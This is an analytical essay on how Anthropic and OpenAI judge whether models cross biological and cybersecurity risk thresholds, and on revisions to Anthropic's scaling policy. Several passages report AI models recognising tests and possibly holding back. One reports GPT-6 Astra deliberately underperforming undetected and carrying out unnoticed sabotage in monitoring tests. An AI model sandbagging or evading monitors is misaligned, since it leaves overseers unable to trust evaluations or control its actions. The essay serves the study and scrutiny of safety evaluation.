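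Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for Claude Mythos Preview. PhD biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic decided that the result would be notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

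The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet. None of the 12 wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own, and these had three to five critical failures each.

None of the 12 people produced a complete protocol. By the earlier arithmetic, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22% for similar users. The model also failed in all five of its solo attempts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 45%. The true rates are probably lower, because these limits ignore how far each protocol fell short. But both limits are far above 1%, and ruling out a rate higher than 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

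The pass mark is also odd because it uses a group's average, while an attacker needs only one good protocol. A group could miss the mark even if one member had written a flawless protocol. The comparison between models is unreliable too. In separate groups of ten, people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but the groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

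This trial's results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial because the two tested different things. This trial tested whether PhD biologists write better protocols with a model, while the laboratory trial tested whether beginners can carry out the work. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and a successful experiment.

Small groups can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In June 2026 Anthropic described an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease with the help of Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That would be worrying, but small groups can easily hide a real advantage.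 When Anthropic held a similar exercise in September with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. With so few teams, a reviewer cannot tell whether the result changed because of the model or the choice of people.

### Saturated, contaminated and recognizable tests

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them or to show that one lacks an ability. Human experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, while Anthropic reported 57.4% for Mythos Preview. Models could still score higher, but the test is no longer useful for ruling out expert-level knowledge.

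Passing such a test does not prove that a model is dangerous. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices in the laboratory trial could use o3, yet 73 of the 77 people with access to models failed to complete the core tasks. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a saturated benchmark whether a model is dangerous or safe.

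The same thing has happened outside biology. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human scores on every task in a set that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. Anthropic concluded that the set no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold, and it now relies more on trends and staff reports, which it describes as noisy and subjective.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The model may then get a high score by recalling answers rather than reasoning. This usually makes it look more capable than it is, so contamination weakens evidence that an ability is present more than evidence that it is absent. It can still give false reassurance in a relative assessment. If the older model had memorized some answers, a new model with a similar score might be much more capable.

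Testers can guard against memorized answers by using unpublished tasks. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics tested Mythos Preview on designing RNA sequences and predicting how well they would work, using data that had never been public. Anthropic reported that the model's average score over eight attempts beat three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the same test, in both design and prediction, but did not beat the best of them. The model could not have memorized the answers, but keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions.

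A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell tests from real use, even when it does not say so. The blogger agrees with Anthropic that this has not distorted the results much so far, but expects later models to get better at recognizing tests. If a model held back during tests, more attempts would not help, because every failure would have the same cause.

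### What an outsider would need to repeat the inference

An outside reviewer who wanted to repeat a developer's inference would need five things. The table applies them to Anthropic's virology trial.

| Item | Why the verdict depends on it | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Another virus might be easier or harder to recover. | A general description of the task |
| Elicitation budget | More time, better tools or more skillful users could improve the protocols. | 16 hours per person, search and research tools, and a model with its safeguards removed |
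| Scoring rule | Graders must agree on which mistakes are critical. | The number of points and critical failures, but not the list |
| Pass mark | It determines which result counts as notable. | An average below 1.8 critical failures |
| Raw results | An average can hide one very good protocol. | Group sizes, averages and some individual results |

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the list of critical failures, since an attacker could learn from it which mistakes to avoid. A reviewer would need to see it in confidence. This is feasible, because Deloitte and Dyno have already graded sensitive tests for the company.

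Reviewers could still disagree even with access to the rubric. In the September tests, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, the rating for help on a par with a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0. A reviewer would need the individual ratings and the reasons for them, because a median would hide the disagreement.

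A reviewer also needs to know when judgment can override the pass mark. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, just below the mark of 0.80 that earlier models had passed. Anthropic found that the model's answers were shorter and skipped details that earned points, and did not treat the lower score as a real loss of ability. This was cautious and probably correct, but a developer could use the same discretion to dismiss a score just above the mark. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

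Evaluators can change a pass mark without biasing the result if they do it blind. Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for virus production after their trial had ended, because they could give participants only small amounts of one material. They did not yet know which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favor either group. They also published their analysis code. Anthropic could take a similar step by publishing a table of the 33 scores from its virology trial, without the protocols. The table would give an attacker very little, and outsiders could use it to calculate their own limits.

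## How do developers decide borderline cases?

Test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a developer still has to make one of four determinations before releasing the model. These determinations differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is weak.

| Determination | What it claims | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | The model has the ability. | Somebody must show that the model is dangerous before stronger safeguards are due. |
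| Not crossed | The model lacks the ability. | The developer must show that the ability is absent, which failed tests rarely do conclusively. |
| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence fits either answer. | The developer has tried to show that the ability is absent and has not succeeded. |
| Treated as crossed for caution | Nothing about the ability. The developer applies the stronger safeguards anyway. | Nobody has to show danger. Anyone who wants to relax the safeguards should have to show that the ability is absent. |

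Developers deciding borderline cases face choices similar to those of a food inspector with a poor thermometer. If the limit is 5 °C and a thermometer accurate only to within 3 °C reads 6 °C, the food could be anywhere from 3 to 9 °C. The inspector cannot rule out that the food is too warm, and could order the kitchen to throw it away without claiming that it is over the limit.

When the evidence is not enough to rule out that a model has an ability, the developer still has to decide whether to treat the model as if it had that ability. Developers often announce the finding and the decision together, but a company could make the finding and then carry on as before.

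### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, stricter safeguards that included measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included a trial of weapons planning, probing by experts and virology questions. After these tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that ASL-3 was designed to prevent. Anthropic describes the activation as a precaution prompted by the model's improved test results. Higher scores were therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, although nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

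OpenAI made similar decisions. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. That model became the subject of a legal complaint.

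The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how cautious such a rating can be. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge and set most of their thresholds at about an 80th-percentile expert's score.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
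| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may know the answer. On the 60-question multiple-choice test, this added 16 correct answers and raised Astra's score from well below the threshold to above it. Astra scored above the threshold on three of four tests, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI also suspects that two of those three tests are saturated. Astra exceeded the threshold on only one of the other two tests.

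OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level for biology. It concluded that Astra need not count as Critical because the model scored below the threshold on four tests of biological design, three of them new. The closest result was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI writes that thresholds for the new tests are difficult to set, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. OpenAI therefore relied on uncertain tests to support both "treated as High" and "not Critical". Both conclusions may be right, but a reviewer would need to know why OpenAI responded to uncertainty by choosing the higher level in one case and the lower level in the other.

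### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level for cybersecurity

OpenAI changed its cybersecurity determination for Astra within a month. The company concluded on August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

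OpenAI paused some of the work for a different reason. After the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, it stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. An outsider would find it hard to tell which delays the threshold caused and which would have happened anyway.

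On September 1 OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that its training data had contained some of the test material. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

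OpenAI's security experts also ran longer assessments. They gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

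The security company Irregular, an outside tester, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A strict reader of OpenAI's framework could dispute the verdict. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert assessments OpenAI describes cover only one browser and one operating system. The request to adapt the browser attack might also count as human intervention, although it gave the model no technical help. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of its targets to protect systems that may still have the flaws. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot work out why OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat hardened targets and Irregular did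 not.

OpenAI's reading was still reasonable, because a model that can break into a widely used browser on its own is dangerous even if nobody has tried it on 30 other systems. Later reviewers can also cite the decision as a precedent for what "many" can mean, though the precedent may not last, since OpenAI had already announced that it would rewrite the framework.

For 25 days, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it continued development under tighter controls. On September 1, it announced both that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on September 3. The framework calls for a halt when a model is at the Critical level, so a less careful developer could avoid a halt by continuing to say it could not rule the level out until its safeguards were ready.

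### What OpenAI had to show before release

The safeguards had to address both misuse by people and harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. In tests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack with its ordinary safeguards, but 92% with Daybreak Blue, a program for security defenders. The safety of the release therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI chooses whom to admit to that program, which tests of the model can't measure.

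OpenAI monitors the model's written reasoning and actions to catch harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise violated restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's ability to underperform undetected weakens any determination that rests on low scores, including the one that Astra is not Critical in biology.

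The framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it gives no number for what is sufficient. OpenAI's leadership decided whether the safeguards met this standard after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can read a public summary of the safeguards report that informed the decision.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

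As a precaution, Anthropic treated three of its strongest 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September), as having crossed CB-1, its biological threshold for non-novel weapons. It judged that none of them had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic believes the models have CB-1 abilities. Anthropic judges in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model has them. But in the detailed section, it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them, and that the test results indicate the model "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards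 are already in place. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it means the company may never have to settle what the threshold means.

The novel-weapons judgments were harder. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but decided that the model fell below the threshold. It still restricted access to some advanced biology, and kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1.

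For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's main evidence was a list of weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, overstated what its designs could do and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. But in the crop-disease exercise from the same month, graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

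These findings are compatible only because the threshold is so high. Anthropic asks whether a model can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and the plant pathologists in the exercise were not necessarily in that group. A model could replace many ordinary specialists and still fall below the threshold.

Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better than the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 in a new round of exercises. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how original its ideas were.

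### What outside commentators accepted and doubted

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, although he rejected Anthropic's separate determination on automated research. He objected that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have changed its biology decision. If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is about seven times the 16 hours that participants had. The threshold does not specify whether a team that works seven times faster has "functionally" gained a specialist, or whether it would have to work 20 times faster. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

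*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but finds the evidence thin. The decision depended heavily on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in an RNA design task had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score. They are most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, although it had arranged outside testing for other risks.

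The commentators' agreement with Anthropic is weaker support than it may seem, because they relied on evidence that Anthropic had chosen, summarized and published. They could check whether the conclusion followed from that evidence, but not whether the unpublished expert comments also supported it.

The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* identifies a more general problem with the burden of proof. A reviewer who wants to show that a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold needs evidence that it can help through the whole process, from design to deployment, while a developer can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so some step will nearly always be uncertain, and decisions will tend toward "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest.

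The reasoning is valid if the step really is missing and the attackers cannot supply it themselves. A model's poor strategic judgment is reassuring if the team using it also has poor judgment. But the recent PhDs in Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team might catch some of the model's bad plans. A reviewer would therefore want the model tested with such a team, and a count of the mistakes that remained.

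The post proposes adding intermediate warning levels based on measurable results, such as how long a task takes or how often people have to correct the model. For example, Anthropic could have committed in advance to stronger safeguards once graders' estimates passed ten working days. Mythos 5.2 would have triggered them, and a reviewer could have checked this without deciding what "functionally substitute" means. The estimate would still be subjective and the developer would still choose the threshold, but it would have to do so before seeing the result.

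### When may caution end?

Treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold makes part of a reviewer's job easier, because the reviewer can check whether the promised safeguards are running without deciding whether the model "significantly" helps anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in such safeguards that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026. A model that Anthropic later used to search the conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse. The gap was probably harmless, but no test of the model's abilities would have revealed it.

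Caution can also make the thresholds matter less than the judgment of the people who apply them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not, and to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But an outsider cannot use a threshold to predict or check such decisions if the developer follows it only when it agrees with the developer's own judgment.

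The developers' published decisions also lack a clear rule for when precautions may stop. OpenAI notes that laboratory studies could change Astra's High rating in biology, but does not specify what they would have to find. Anthropic has already relaxed a precaution on Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, without reversing a determination. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. Blocking fewer harmless requests need not make a model more dangerous, but a reviewer would also need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

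Harmless and dangerous requests are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. It also warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The difficulty is a good reason to relax filters slowly, but a reviewer can't use it to judge when they have become too loose.

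A developer that adopts safeguards as a precaution could state in advance what evidence would justify relaxing them. For example, Anthropic could have promised to keep the ASL-3 protections until a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success rate. The laboratory trial with novices, which included Claude Opus 4 among its models, would not have met that condition, because the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates extended to 2.62. Without such a rule, a company eager to relax its safeguards could have cited the trial's null result.

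## How has Anthropic changed its thresholds?

A promise to apply safeguards above a threshold is weaker if the developer can change the threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains most of these revisions. Some added thresholds or oversight, but many gave the company more flexibility.

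A developer can change a threshold in four ways. Take the food code again, with its 5 °C limit.

- **Wording.** The code now allows 8 °C.
- **Test.** Inspectors used to put a thermometer in the food, and now each inspector decides how to tell whether it is cold enough.
- **Consequence.** A kitchen that fails used to close, and now it gets a letter.
- **Reading.** The code stays the same, but inspectors begin to treat 5 °C as an early warning instead of a limit.

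The same kitchen could stay open because of a change in the code's wording, test or consequence, or because inspectors read the code differently. An outsider can find the first three by comparing two versions of the code. A new reading doesn't change the text, so the outsider would have to compare the inspectors' decisions.

| Version | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.0 | Anthropic allegedly treated a limit as an early warning (disputed) | Reading |
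| 2.0, October 2024 | The autonomous-replication threshold became a checkpoint that prompts more testing | Consequence |
| 2.0 | Tests fixed in advance gave way to a general argument that a model is far from the threshold | Test |
| 2.0 | Informal estimates replaced a sixfold safety buffer | Test |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance | Test |
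| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard stopped covering more kinds of insider | Consequence |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The implied promise to pause disappeared | Consequence |
| 3.0 | Stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry | Consequence |
| 3.0 | Anthropic no longer had to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not show otherwise | Test |
| 3.0 | The weapons thresholds got new definitions | Wording |
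| 3.3, May 2026 | The novel-weapons threshold now requires a model to replace scarce experts | Wording |

### Version 2.0 loosened the tests

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to earn money, run copies of itself and become hard to shut down. A model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that the original threshold had partly been a stand-in while the company learned more about the threats. It no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for the ASL-3 safeguards.

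Version 2.0 also stopped requiring Anthropic to specify its tests in advance. Anthropic instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The saturated biology and research tests described earlier support this argument only in showing that a company should replace its tests often. The company could still choose each new test and pass mark before it sees a model's results.

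The sixfold buffer was a margin for growth in effective compute, which counts both the computation used in training and improvements in algorithms. If a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, the tests were supposed to give a warning at about 1. Version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further training and research would improve the test results. Anthropic considered the science of evaluation too immature to set the buffer's size precisely.

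The company had already failed to meet this requirement. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.
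- The evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the buffer. It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the missing buffer. But an informal estimate is much harder for a reviewer to check than compliance with a three-month interval or a sixfold margin.

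The revision also set off a dispute about how to read the policy. In the discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic complained that Anthropic's evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus had wrongly described the original policy's ASL-3 threshold as only a "yellow line", or early warning. Someone replying from Anthropic's side called this a difference in terminology. The two also disagreed about whether a promise to test models "routinely" meant at least every six months.

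Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says that if its text is unintentionally ambiguous, the company will follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The company then aims to clarify the text in the next update. This rule is practical, but it means that Anthropic decides what its own thresholds require in the cases where a reviewer might disagree.

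### Two small revisions before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described version 2.1 of its policy, from March 31, 2025, as a minor clarification. It made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, but it also dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic reasoned that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This explains why it might not define a complete "level 4", but not why it could not define a test for each separate threshold in advance.

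Less than two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Had the promise remained in place, outsiders could reasonably have expected to see the tests for the next level by then.

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, days before the release of Opus 4. It changed a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the groups the standard covered, but the footnote excluded the employees with the best opportunity to steal the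 weights.

Anthropic reasoned from its threat models that a weapons disaster would most likely require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought those employees added little to the risk. This is plausible, but one thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy.

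Feasibility may also have been a factor. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the later rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that colleagues had interpreted the security standard differently. Some believed it should stop even skilled employees with authorized access, while others assumed a lower bar. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time the company had, and thinks Anthropic probably met the lower bar without some of its most demanding new controls. He doesn't say that this caused the change to the footnote, but an outsider comparing the two explanations would want to know whether Anthropic could have met the old wording on the day it released Opus 4.

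### Version 3.0 removed the implied pause

Until 2026, the policy described what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest steps.

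Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this sequence with two lists, one of the company's own plans and one of recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. At the novel-weapons threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to send policymakers recommendations. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that the strong argument called for at the non-novel threshold also cover well-resourced attackers. It says this would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, a level meant to stop theft by states.

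In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promises were also conditional. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead.

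In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. But "highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so a model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger the promise. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause in other circumstances.

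Version 3.0 also changed who bears the burden of proof. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Under the new policy, it will "discuss whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds". As a precaution, the company has continued to treat models as having crossed the non-novel weapons threshold, though its policy no longer requires this.

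Anthropic removed useful detail when it redefined the weapons thresholds. An appendix to version 2.2 said that the lower threshold concerned attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialized expertise. It compared what they could do with a model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The policy now has no equivalent for non-novel weapons, so a reviewer has less guidance on what "significantly help" means. The new thresholds also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic gave no explanation, though it may have decided that such weapons were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe on the scale it worries about.

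### The pressure not to declare a crossing

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to a combination of ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show that the risk was either low or high.

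According to Karnofsky, this made the old policy hard to keep. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting the company's products so much that the effect would be similar. He expected competitors close behind Anthropic to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thought other people would see a pause as a false alarm without convincing evidence of danger.

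As a result, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have done the company great damage with little public benefit. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of it. But such pressure can affect even honest staff. If the evidence about a model is evenly balanced, and only one answer would stop the company's work for a year, they will probably look harder for flaws in the evidence for that answer.

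Thresholds that a developer applies to itself have a serious problem. If crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences, the developer has a reason to prepare for them, but also to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best where its goals were ambitious but achievable. He credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for weapons-related requests, because the goal gave many teams a shared reason to cooperate. He considers the security goals for the higher thresholds far from achievable.

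Removing the consequence of crossing a threshold relieves the pressure on a company to decide that it hasn't crossed it, but the threshold then requires less of the company. An independent reviewer could also relieve that pressure by deciding whether the threshold has been crossed, since the reviewer's own business would not stop if it had. Karnofsky supports external review of Anthropic's risk assessments, but he describes the practice as experimental and worries that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer.

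### Was it a broken promise?

A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The critic said that Anthropic employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. The critic had long considered that level of security unachievable and had expected Anthropic to rewrite the requirement before it applied.

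Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he notes that the policy always allowed revisions, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits. His case is reasonable, since promising to take a harmful step does not make the step wise. The critic's complaint still matters to a reviewer, because if a company can remove a consequence when it expects to face it, outsiders cannot rely on that consequence, even if removing it is the right decision.

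Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused if necessary, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added new measures. They prefer the last option and value the two main additions, a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models used only inside the company.

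Williams and Freund also worry that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They are also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They were less worried than some critics about losing the pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to stop. Their doubt was probably realistic, but it implies that the old policy constrained Anthropic less than it appeared to.

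### A new threshold for novel weapons

Three months after version 3.0, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It printed the old and new wordings side by side in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" |
| What the model does | "significantly help" them make or obtain weapons and use them | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
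| Possible harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

Anthropic called this a clarification of what it had always meant, but it wrote in the policy's changelog that the update "revises" the threshold to better track the threat it is concerned about. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks "revises" is the accurate word. He calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, because a model can now provide any amount of other help without crossing it.

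He is right about the kind of help, but the new threshold requires less severe harm. A model that replaced a leading specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 could cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required far greater harm. A model that greatly sped up an expert team's work without replacing anyone could cross only the old threshold.

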